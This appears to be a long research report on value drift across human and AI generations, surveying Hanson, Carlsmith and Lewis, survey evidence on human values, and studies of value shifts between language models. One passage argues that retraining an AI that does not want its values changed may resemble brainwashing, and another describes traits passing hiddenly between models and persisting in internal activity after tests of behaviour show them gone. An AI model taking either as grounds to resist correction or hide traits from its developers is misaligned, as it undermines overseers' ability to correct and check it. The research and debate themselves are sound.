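This consistency weakens the parity argument, which depended on our accepting value change in our descendants, because Hanson no longer accepts a large part of that change. Objecting only to the last few centuries of change wouldn't solve the problem, since the changes people usually cite to show that past drift was no catastrophe, above all abolition, happened in those centuries. In *Our Big Oops* he blames much of the drift on admired activists who pushed for big changes mostly unrelated to adaptive pressures. He doesn't mention abolitionists there, but they fit the description well. If his theory doesn't distinguish abolition from decay, it measures something other than moral worth.

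Hanson defends his standard by arguing that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through a long line of descendants needs the line to survive. This shows that survival is necessary but not that it is enough, because a lineage may survive by giving up whatever its founders hoped it would achieve. An AI culture might, for example, compete better if it stopped devoting resources to humans. Hanson had seen a version of this problem in *On Evolved Values*. He wrote that further evolution would probably lead our descendants to value simply having more descendants, and called this "one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions I know". Descendants with that value would still be highly adaptive.

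A reader commenting on Hanson's 2026 post questioned whether the standard is clear. If an adaptive culture is one that spreads successfully, the reader wrote, then pre-modern cultures were not adaptive, because they lost to modern culture. Hanson can answer that modern culture is winning now in a way that will make it lose later, as its birth rates suggest. Any judgement about adaptiveness therefore depends on how far ahead one looks, including judgements about AI cultures that do well in their first few decades.

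Hanson's new position also weakens his complaint that stopping AI systems from changing would take "unprecedented powers" over descendants, because his own remedies for human drift are ambitious too. He considers splitting the world into many small groups with deep cultural differences, or replacing natural selection of cultures with some other process, and admits that each would be hard and might not work. He might reply that he wants to repair the process by which values change, not pick the resulting values. That separates his view from a plan to preserve a fixed list of values, but much less from Carlsmith's suggestion, which also leaves the outcome open. The two then disagree mainly about whether the process should select for survival or for what people would endorse.

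### The power of one generation over the next

C. S. Lewis warned against steering descendants in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith examines in his companion essay. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others, and that much of it is the power of earlier generations over later ones. He imagined an age that had gained complete control over human character through eugenics, conditioning before birth and a perfected psychology of propaganda. Everybody born afterwards would be what that age had chosen to make them, and the last generations would have the least power. Even within the dominant age, only a small group, the Conditioners, would make these choices, and the result would be the rule of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions".

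Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis thought the Conditioners would differ from them in their relation to morality as well as in their power. He believed in an objective moral law, recognised in some form by every great tradition, and called it the Tao. A Roman father who taught his son that it was sweet to die for his country, and believed it, was passing on a standard that bound them both. Lewis compared him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. If the father merely found it useful for his son to believe this, he was more like a poultry-keeper, raising birds for purposes they know nothing about. The Conditioners would regard conscience as something they manufacture, so they could not consult it when deciding what kind of conscience to produce. Lewis thought they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

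Lewis accepted that morality needed some criticism and some real development, so long as the changes came from people who understood its spirit. Such a person might show, for instance, that one precept conflicts with another that its defenders consider more fundamental. Carlsmith applies a similar test to Aristotle. Lewis objected to people who stand outside all existing values and redesign them.

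Carlsmith takes the warning seriously because the people who first build very powerful AI systems could end up in something like the Conditioners' position. Even if the whole world voted on future values, the voters would be few compared with the people and AI systems who would live with the result. But he rejects the claim that shaping later values without an objective moral law has to be tyranny. Lewis argues that things would be terrible without such a law, but that doesn't show that it exists. And if it doesn't exist, then by Lewis's reasoning ordinary parents are tyrants too, since a small child has no settled values to consult and parents have to form some of the child's character themselves.

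Carlsmith also denies that when an earlier generation uses its freedom, it takes freedom away from a later one. He imagines that he can create either Alice, who wants paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and that whoever he creates will receive a machine that can make paperclips or joy. He creates Bob because he knows Bob will use the machine to make joy. Bob can still think for as long as he likes and is able to choose paperclips, but he picks joy because he loves it. Every mind has causes it did not choose, and Carlsmith doesn't think Bob is less free because one of those causes was a person.

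This is a good answer to the claim that Bob is a slave, but Bob's freedom doesn't settle whether his creator behaved well. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Even if each copy were as free as Bob and as glad to exist, we would still call the arrangement tyrannical. The copies' gratitude is no better as evidence than our approval of the changes that produced us.

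If people decline to influence future values, something else will. Carlsmith names other people, who have no more right to do it, and blind natural processes, which have produced smallpox, dementia and parasitic wasps. He doesn't think either deserves special status in principle, though he thinks leaving things alone is often wise. Leaving things alone is even harder with AI systems. A child is born with a human nature that its parents didn't design, but an AI system's values have no comparably natural default, and developers influence those values even when they aren't trying to.

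Carlsmith thinks that repeated training might at some point give an AI system values it does not want changed. If the system also has morally important interests, continuing to train it could resemble brainwashing. He thinks reprogramming a person might be justified to stop a murder, as shooting the murderer would be. Reprogramming someone who peacefully stacks boxes of paperclips in her own garden, merely because her tastes differ from ours, would be much harder to justify. By the same reasoning, developers could have good grounds to make an AI system respect people's lives and property, but weaker grounds to remake a peaceful system that wants to stay as it is.

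### How much guidance, and for whom

Carlsmith is uneasy about control for reasons beyond how it treats individual minds. Pushed far enough, the fragility argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, and Carlsmith thinks ordinary selfishness makes this conclusion harder to avoid. Many people want pleasure and status mainly for themselves and those close to them, so one person's ideal future can look poor to another. He recommends being wary of even asking how much we would like the universe another person would create with unlimited power.

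The case for guidance still stands, but this changes the sort of guidance it can support. Someone who wants the future to reflect their own values exactly will regard most other humans as a threat, while those who want values to change through argument, consent and fair institutions can share the task with people they disagree with. Carlsmith favours the second approach. He thinks civilisation needs to become far wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about the long run, and that the choice would also have to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate. He doubts we would be ready soon, even with very intelligent AI systems to help.

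The philosopher Martin Golding had already questioned whose good such guidance should serve. In *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972), he argued that we owe it to our descendants to promote conditions for a good life only if they belong to our moral community. That depends on whether our idea of a good life is relevant to them, given what they are like and how they live, and we know less about this the further ahead we look. Golding concluded that we are less likely to have an obligation to promote the good of more distant generations, and he thought we would do better to concentrate on nearer ones.

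Golding's view counts against grand plans for the remote future, because the planners can't know whether their ideal will still suit anyone. It counts equally against Hanson's claim that we should indulge descendants whatever they come to value, since Golding thinks descent alone doesn't put anyone in our moral community. We do seem to owe some things to people whose ideals we don't share, such as not leaving them buried poison, but a duty not to harm people is different from a duty to help them flourish by standards we may not understand. If Golding is right about the duty to help, human descendants lose their claim to our help as their idea of the good moves away from ours, and AI successors have such a claim only if they share enough of our idea of the good to begin with.

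## How far human values have changed and what has limited them

Whether future people will share much of our idea of a good life depends on what limits change in human values. The most likely limit is inherited psychology. If it constrains values strongly, they will stay within a limited range however many generations pass, and people who accept drift in their descendants are accepting only drift within that range. If it constrains them weakly, our descendants could come to hold almost any values, and the parity argument becomes harder to answer.

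### Hanson and Garfinkel on human plasticity

Hanson sees no obvious limit to how far human values can change, because he thinks culture already lets people express a very wide range of them. He has also said that past changes in values look like a random walk, where each step goes in a random direction, and that such a path has no visible boundary.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that biology strongly biases people towards certain values, and that human values would certainly not drift arbitrarily far if technology stopped developing. He thinks new technology and economic change have done much more than random drift to transform human societies. The average society of 1000 CE was very different from that of 10,000 BCE, and he guesses that the difference would have been less than half as large without them. On this view, farmers' values changed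 in significant part because they farmed, rather than a change in values leading them to take up farming.

Hanson and Garfinkel can both accept that human values have varied enormously. They disagree about what would happen if people went back to living as their ancestors did. Garfinkel's view implies that many of the old values would return, because the same psychology would be responding to the same conditions. On Hanson's view, values follow a random walk, so they would have no tendency to return. But Hanson's later account of cultural drift gives Garfinkel some support. It suggests that people in rich societies are partly reverting to the habits of foragers, as they would if that psychology still influenced their values.

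Some differences between societies look like accidents. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are more similar. Garfinkel called this a good example and added that most of Europe has been Christian, and most of the Middle East Muslim, for more than a thousand years. He still expects technology to matter more over very long periods, because it affects which kinds of society survive. He thought random drift might become more important if selection between societies weakened. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, Hanson believes this selection has already weakened.

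A reader of Hanson's post asked how many dimensions his random walk had, which affects whether values ever return to where they started. A random walk along a line or on a flat grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually. On a three-dimensional grid the chance is only about one in three, and it falls as dimensions are added. Values can differ in many more than three ways, so a lineage on a true random walk would probably never return to its original values. But even a walk along a line can go any distance before it returns. Hanson's conclusion therefore follows if human values move at random, and testing it means checking whether anything pulls them back.

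### What people in different societies agree on

Researchers can't watch values change over thousands of years, but they can compare societies that have developed in different ways. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, used a questionnaire in which people rated 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers grouped most of these values into ten types. Benevolence, for example, covers helpfulness, honesty, forgiveness, loyalty and responsibility towards people close to oneself, while universalism covers equality and social justice for everyone.

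Schwartz and Bardi began with representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries. On average, people put benevolence first, followed by self-direction and universalism, then security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition, with power last. To see how widely people shared this ranking, they compared each country's ratings with the average for the others. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, averaged 0.92 and was lowest in Chile, at 0.80. They then repeated the comparison with about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and about 19,000 students in 54, and got averages of 0.90 and 0.91.

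One possible explanation is that neighbouring countries copied one another. If so, each country should resemble its own region more than it resembles the world. Outside Africa, the regional correlations were only about 0.01 higher than the global ones. This gives little support to copying between neighbours, but it doesn't rule out influences that reach every region, such as modern schooling.

Africa was the main exception. Black African teachers and students put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Schwartz and Bardi suspected that unreliable answers explained part of the mismatch in a few of these samples. But the African samples agreed closely with one another, with average correlations of 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students. They therefore seem to reflect a real alternative ranking, which means that human nature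 doesn't fix the order of people's values.

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, including small ones that international surveys miss, for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. In 961 of 962 cases, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed dominance.

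These results are good evidence that human moralities have something in common, but people who agree on such general terms can still disagree about something as serious as slavery. A slaveholder and an abolitionist could both put benevolence first and differ about who was entitled to it. Deference to superiors is also on the list of shared virtues, and many slaveholders would have approved of it. Even a high correlation can hide many differences. In Schwartz and Bardi's data, teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten value types.

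How much of the agreement comes from biology is also unclear. Schwartz and Bardi say there is no definitive empirical answer and propose two causes: people resist values that clash with human nature, and those who raise children discourage values that would make group life unworkable. They suggest that benevolence comes first because a group whose members did not support one another would be full of conflict and might not survive.

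Human nature would keep pulling values back as long as people kept their present psychology, while the demands of group life would do so only as long as people depended on one another. Those demands might weaken if machines did most of the work that people now do together. But AI systems that had to cooperate might face some of the same demands, even without a human psychology.

### What twin studies add

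Twin studies are the usual way to measure how far genes explain differences in people's attitudes. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins points to genes. In the simplest version, researchers calculate the correlation between twins' answers for each kind of twin, then double the difference. If identical twins' answers correlated at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, they would attribute 40 per cent of the variation to genes. Critics object that parents and friends may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would make this estimate too high.

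Hatemi and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic Influences on Political Ideologies*, pooled data on more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies and found genetic influence on almost every measure of ideology they tried. They noted that earlier large studies had attributed 30 to 60 per cent of the variation in social and political attitudes to genes.

These percentages measure how much genetic differences account for differences between people in one population, not how strongly genes limit changes in human values. If love of one's children were wholly genetic and everyone had it equally, its heritability would be undefined because there would be no differences to explain. A whole population can also change in a highly heritable trait. Height is strongly heritable, yet average height has risen greatly in many countries as children have eaten better. Attitudes could likewise shift across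 all families at once.

Genes make children resemble their parents more than upbringing alone would, and the mix of genes in a large population usually changes slowly. This gives some reason to expect values to persist over a few generations, but we can't infer from it how far they could move if people grew up in very different conditions.

### Forty years of diverging attitudes

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, measured change directly with the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world since 1981. They analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured how widely the averages were spread. If countries were becoming more alike, the spread would shrink.

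The spread grew for 27 of the 40 values, and most for those concerning individual freedom and obedience. Between the first round and the last, it grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Jackson and Medvedev illustrate the pattern with Australia and Pakistan.

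| Measure | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest survey | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share naming obedience as important in children | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
| How justifiable divorce is (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Two countries that had roughly agreed about obedience in children moved in opposite directions within about forty years. A constraint strong enough to hold such attitudes in place should have prevented that. These countries were extreme cases, however. Averaged over all 40 values, the spread between countries grew by about 0.004 per round on the 0-to-1 scale, or roughly 0.024 over the whole period, and the sharpest increases had levelled off by the fifth round.

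The changes also followed patterns. Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout, and neighbouring countries became more alike even as the world as a whole diverged. The review *Cultures and Persons* describes an analysis of 49 countries by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who found that growing wealth predicted a rise in values favouring personal freedom, and vice versa. Welzel filled in missing early surveys by projecting later trends backwards, so this evidence is only suggestive. It fits Garfinkel's view that much value change is a response to economic conditions, although values also seem to affect those conditions.

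### Changed minds or new people

In 1972, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few supported one that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question. A change like this could happen because people changed their minds, or because older people died and younger people with different views replaced them.

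Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested these explanations on 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey had interviewed the same people three times, about two years apart. If people's views change for good, their second answer should predict the third better than their first answer does. If they have settled views and only waver now and then, the first two answers should be equally good predictors. Kiley and Vaisey expressed this as

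expected third answer = *α* + *φβ* × (second answer) + (1 − *φ*)*β* × (first answer).

Here *β* measures how predictable people are, *α* is a constant, and *φ* is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. This share is 0.5 if views are settled and approaches 1 if changes last.

For most measures *φ* fell between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they had only been wavering, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 or so people, fewer than 1 per cent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. About 40 per cent of the measures showed no evidence of lasting change, and none showed it in more than 5 per cent of people. Where age made a difference,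 young people were usually the ones who changed.

The method would miss a shift that moved everyone in the same direction at once, because the shift would go into the constant *α* and leave *φ* unchanged. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), the same two sociologists reanalysed the data with a method that can also detect shifts in the average. Across 536 combinations of a question and a group of respondents, settled views explained the answers better in 71 per cent of cases and lasting change in 16 per cent, while the rest were unclear. Only three measures showed lasting change in every group. One was whether people had a gun at home, which is reassuring about the method, because people who get a gun usually keep it. A model with no change in people's underlying views or in the average answer fitted 83 per cent of cases acceptably, but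 each group took part for only about four years.

Longer studies find more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, combined six long-running panel studies from five countries, covering 428 measures. He found strong evidence that people change permanently as they go through life, partly in response to their own earlier experiences, but that these changes are small compared with the lasting differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers having asked whether people change rather than how much. Across 609 items from seven surveys, change within individuals was common but generally small.

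*Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, another analysis of the World Values Survey, found that differences between generations matter most on sensitive issues, where they explain most of the change. Attitudes to homosexuality changed more consistently across countries than anything else it covered, though large changes were uncommon overall.

This supports Hanson's claim that human values drift mostly because new people replace old ones. It also means that human lifespans slow the drift, since replacing a population's adults takes decades. But slow replacement doesn't limit how far values can eventually drift. Adults who keep the views they formed at twenty do nothing to stop their children from forming different ones, or their grandchildren from moving further in the same direction.

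Broad values may be steadier across generations than opinions about particular issues. Smallenbroek and Stanciu's *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from 2008 to 2019, measuring general values instead of views on topics such as divorce. It found few differences between people born at different times. One country over eleven years is limited evidence, but the result fits the international studies, in which people agree about general aims much more than about what those aims require.

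### Decades of answers and millennia of change

The World Values Survey covers about forty years, little more than one thirty-year human generation, so it provides almost no evidence about whether human values level off after a hundred generations. Ethnographies and international comparisons cover a wider range of societies, but all of them are recent. Comparing these societies would not reveal a change in values that all of humanity shared, such as one caused by the spread of farming or writing.

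How much human values appear to change also depends on which questions researchers ask. Opinion surveys can make values look changeable because they concentrate on disputed questions and seldom ask about things on which everybody agrees, as the fate of the interracial marriage question shows. They tend to miss both values that never change, such as wanting one's children to live, and changes that are already complete. Questionnaires about abstract values can make values look stable, because hardly anyone will rate honesty as unimportant.

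These studies also cannot distinguish drift from change that earlier people would have endorsed on reflection, because the surveys show only that opinion changed. Many Australians of 1981 might have come to accept divorce if they had heard the arguments their grandchildren heard.

The evidence seems to favour Garfinkel on the broad claim. People in very different societies care about much the same general things, which an unlimited random walk probably wouldn't produce. But the studies don't show any firm limit on how such people might treat outsiders, animals or one another. Hanson could accept all the findings and still argue that human descendants who love their families and keep their promises might build a world we would hate.

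### Technologies that could weaken the anchor

Even if shared human psychology strongly limits how far values change, that limit lasts only as long as the psychology does. Hanson expects genetic engineering to allow larger changes to human nature than culture can make by itself. Once parents can choose the traits that shape their children's temperaments, they can change the psychology that people share. They might change it very little if most of them want children like themselves. But small choices could add up over generations, and later parents would be choosing with minds that earlier parents had altered.

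Hanson also expects brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains. An emulation would begin with the plasticity of the person it copied, and engineers might then be able to edit its mind directly. One reader saw a tension between this and Hanson's book, which used social science to predict how emulations would live and what they would value. Such predictions are possible only if human psychology limits how people respond to new conditions. Another participant in the discussion with Garfinkel thought that the values of humans 150,000 years ago, humans now and even Hanson's emulations were not all that different on a more absolute scale. That may be true of unedited emulations, but it is harder to say of minds whose owners can remove jealousy or grief.

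AI assistants could change human values sooner, without altering anyone's brain or genes. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (July 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind present a mathematical model of how this might happen. They represent each person's values as a point in a many-dimensional space and give each person an assistant. Circumstances favour some set of values, which moves as the world changes. At every step, people learn from experience and move a fraction *w* of the way towards the favoured values. Meanwhile, the assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values, updated at a rate *λ*, and pulls the user back towards that average with strength *α*.

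When circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, people's values end up trailing behind by

*v* × (*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*).

By default, the simulations use *w* = 0.05 and *λ* = 0.1. At these settings, people lag 20 steps behind the times without any pull from assistants, 40 steps when the strength of that pull, *α*, is 0.1, and 120 steps when it is 0.5. An assistant that learns faster holds people back less. If its learning speed, *λ*, rises to 0.5 while *α* stays at 0.1, the lag falls to 24 steps.

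In this version people's values still change as fast as the world does, but with a delay. But if people's values also shape the institutions around them, people who cling to old values slow those institutions, which gives people less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". Under the formula, if institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn, society moves at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, and at a third of that speed once assistants pull as strongly as they learn (*α* = *λ*).

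So assistants could become a new limit on how far human values drift. They would hold people to their own recent values, whatever those were, rather than to a shared human nature. If someone had drifted into cruelty, their assistant would help them stay cruel.

The model produces this slowdown partly because Tomašev and colleagues assume that an assistant pulls its user only towards what the user used to value. They have not fitted the model to data on real people. Some of the evidence they cite for AI influence shows AI systems moving people away from what they had believed, which the basic model cannot represent. In one experiment, brief conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In another, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy.

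The proposed remedy is to weaken an assistant's pull when its user's values no longer suit the times, but somebody has to decide which values suit the times. In the model, this is given, and people score higher the better they fit their circumstances. A high score isn't meant to imply that they are morally right. A person who refused to go along with a brutal regime would score badly, as they would by Hanson's standard of adaptiveness.

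An extension of the model, which is closer to the persuasion experiments, adds a fixed set of values that the developer chooses and every assistant promotes. Tomašev and colleagues find that this makes different groups' values converge even when the groups have little influence on one another. It might preserve values that would otherwise have drifted, but they would then depend on a document that a company can rewrite. If each new AI model came with different principles, changes between AI generations would spread to users, and human values would no longer be a separate baseline for judging AI drift.

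## What AI systems inherit from people and how their values shift between models

If AI assistants can change their users' values, it matters what keeps the assistants' own values stable. Inherited psychology limits, at least loosely, how far human values drift. An AI system has no genes, so any such limit has to come from the way developers make it.

### Three possible anchors

Human writing is the most likely thing to keep values stable from one model to the next. When developers train a new model from scratch, they can use much the same novels, court judgments and internet arguments as they used for the last one, even if the last one turned out odd. Barnett relied on this when he predicted that even unaligned AI systems would have partly familiar values. Human ratings could also keep values stable, since raters who dislike cruelty will mark it down in every new model. So could written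 principles, because a company can reuse them word for word.

Human text, ratings and a company's principles are all easier to change than a genome. The text expresses many attitudes and doesn't determine which ones a model will act on. Ratings depend on who the raters are and what they notice, and a company can rewrite its principles in an afternoon.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied how much the later stages of training affect a model's values. They trained small, pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models further and, at intervals, asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in the answers came early in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. When a Llama model trained on the WildChat dataset, its probability of giving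 a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of that stage. When the same model trained on the Alpaca dataset, that probability rose by only 0.01, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

The next stage, preference optimisation, teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. It usually changed stances less, because the two answers in standard datasets tend to express nearly the same values. Still, one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that clearly differed in values, this stage could reshape a model's stances too.

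Two models with identical pretraining can take different positions on immigration because they imitate different examples afterwards. WildChat consists of people's conversations with an earlier AI system, and Bhatia and colleagues think their models probably became neutral by copying GPT-3.5's habit of avoiding controversial questions. This was a weak form of inheritance between models, and probably nobody planned it. The questions were all about subjects on which people also disagree, so the results don't show that fine-tuning could as easily remove a model's preference for kindness over cruelty.

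### What happens when human input shrinks

Human text constrains later AI systems less as more of their training text comes from earlier ones. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) studies this process with a very simple model that only counts which words follow which. The model generates text, a new model learns from it, and the cycle repeats. Rare words and phrases disappear first, because a word that happens not to appear in one round is hard to recover in the next. In the basic version, the share of text replaced in each round affects how fast the text drifts but not where it ends up. If moral views behaved like words, unusual ones would disappear before common ones, but nobody has shown that they do.

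Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, ran a similar cycle with eight real language models. In each of five generations, they reset the models to their original state and retrained them on a pool of one another's writing. The models drifted together towards a style with fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". When Phi-2 wrote 90 per cent of the pool instead of an equal share, the other models drifted in the same direction but fell about two and a half generations behind, and they didn't end up writing more like Phi-2. Filling a quarter or half of the pool with human text also slowed the drift without changing its direction.

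This is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes that human text will act as an anchor, since such text may only slow the drift. But five generations may be too few to show whether the drift would level off. Suppose, as in the earlier made-up example, that when a share *h* of the text comes from people, it removes that share of the accumulated drift each generation. If each generation adds *d* units of drift, the total levels off at *d*/*h*, which is 10*d* if a tenth of the text comes from people. In the early generations, such a weak anchor would look much like a delay. Liu and Han measured style, and values may respond to human text differently.

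Rewards from automatic checks, without any human judgement, could also weaken the anchor. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies how training on such rewards changes a model's language. It proves that imitating example text can move that language only so far from where it started, while training on automatically checked rewards has no such limit. In experiments on tasks new to the models, the checked rewards did cause more drift than imitation did. Models that started identical and trained on the same task also became harder for one another to understand, so the drift had no single predictable direction.

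Language and values are different, but both could drift for the same reason. If a reward depends only on the right answer, it does nothing to keep anything else in place. Developers could add a penalty for changing too much, but the paper also proves that limiting language drift limits the model's expected reward. New kinds of problem are also where companies most want progress.

### Traits that survive a chain of models

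Even careful filtering may not control what one AI system passes to another. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that models can transmit traits through seemingly unrelated data, a phenomenon they called subliminal learning. In the usual set-up, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a "student" model on the numbers alone. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat".

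The effect is most reliable when teacher and student started as the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved that, in this case, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also pass between different models if the training questions cover a wide enough range of subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits can transfer in clusters, so a student may pick up more than the trait its teacher had.

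Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting only a small add-on to a model. In its experiments, the effect disappeared when training could change the whole model. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains that result too.

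A single transfer is weak evidence of what happens over many AI generations. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested ten generations in a row. They trained a small Qwen model to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They discarded any output that contained words, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Each copy wrote the numbers used to train the next. They ran three of these chains. The first models mentioned owls every time they had to choose an animal. The next generation did so 55.6 per cent of the time, and the tenth 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers.

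Copying fidelity, meaning how closely a successor's values match those of its maker, was therefore poor. But the preference for owls lasted better in the models' internal activity than in their answers. Vo and colleagues measured how far each model's internal activity had moved from the original model's in the direction associated with preferring owls. The tenth generation still had more than half of the first model's shift. When they removed the standing instructions used in training, these models stopped mentioning owls, but the internal shift remained. Adding that shift to an untouched copy of the original model made it mention owls. A developer who tested only the models' behaviour, without those instructions, would have concluded that the preference was gone.

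These conditions favoured transmission. Vo and colleagues used the cheap training method under dispute, and chose two of the three chains because their first models produced plenty of usable numbers. A liking for owls is also very different from a view about human welfare.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied traits closer to values, including flattery, contempt for humanity and a general tendency to give harmful advice. They trained each model on text that openly expressed its predecessor's trait. When every new model started from the original and imitated its predecessor, the trait usually held steady or faded. In one set of 270 runs, it grew substantially in only 12. Small changes in the setup could also prevent growth. A superstitious optimism grew when the researchers began with 24 examples but almost vanished when they began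 with 26. Models whose traits grew tended to become incoherent, and one eventually answered in strings of lucky emojis.

The result changed when Roe and colleagues trained each model from the last one instead of starting afresh. Here they used preference optimisation to reward answers like the predecessor's over answers like the original model's. Some traits grew each round until they were extreme, while the models remained fairly coherent. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this.

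The experiments suggest that an AI lineage can have an anchor, but it may be the common starting point more than the human text. Real development falls between the two versions, because companies train new models from scratch but also update released ones. Roe and colleagues warn that repeated updates based on user feedback could amplify a trait users like, such as flattery. All their models were far smaller than the leading ones and learned from small datasets, so the rates they found may not apply to leading models.

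### From one release to the next

Chain experiments show how values could shift between models, but researchers can measure actual shifts by asking successive released models the same questions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, the largest such study described so far in this report. They gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 situations that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy, for about 150,000 answers per model. They converted these answers into scores on Schwartz's ten value types and compared them with the answers of about 95,000 people.

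Most models were unlike the average person. The mean distance from the human average was 0.984 for the closed models and 0.752 for the open ones, while the average distance between people was 0.527. Most of the closed models came closest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, a type that made up about a tenth of the survey's respondents. Zhang and colleagues also mapped the GPT, Qwen and Llama families over several releases and found that each family's answers became more concentrated. They conclude that training "crystallises" values into a narrow core.

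Their own figures for individual models are less tidy.

| Model | Spread of answers | Distance from average person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.027 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.079 | 0.764 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.480 | 0.608 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.128 | 1.505 |

GPT-5's answers are more spread out than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and slightly closer to the average person's. The trend Zhang and colleagues report for this family starts with GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely follow a question, so some of the apparent concentration may just reflect models getting better at answering surveys. The maps also reduce ten dimensions to two, which can distort how dense a cluster looks.

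I put even less weight on the finding that about half of a representative group of models have a narrower spread of answers than any country. A country's spread comes from many people, while a model's comes from one system in many situations, and one person who filled in the survey 625 times would also have a narrow spread.

Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning made the models' answers less spread out and shifted their centre, but the direction of the shift depended on the developer. Qwen's tuning moved answers almost directly towards the human average. Llama's tuning strayed far from that direction in early models and less in later ones.

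This looks more like the effect of developers' choices than drift that happens by itself. Developers choose the examples and rewards, but it is hard to believe that several companies separately decided to make their assistants value stimulation. Zhang and colleagues think people probably favour positive-sounding values both when they write and when they rate model outputs, and that training amplifies this preference. By the definition used here, such a change is still drift if the people responsible would not endorse it on reflection, and we can't learn whether they would from a survey of models.

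Some evidence also suggests that models from different companies are converging. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests models acting as agents, finds a broadly shared ranking of values with local exceptions, such as GPT-5.4 Mini, which ranked purity second and care only fifth, the reverse of the usual order. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) finds that newer and larger models tend to have more extreme and fixed moral preferences than earlier ones. Yet models can converge with one another without becoming more like people. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) finds that, across four consecutive versions of one model family, the balance between seeking rewards and avoiding losses became more human-like, but the extra weight that people give to losses almost disappeared.

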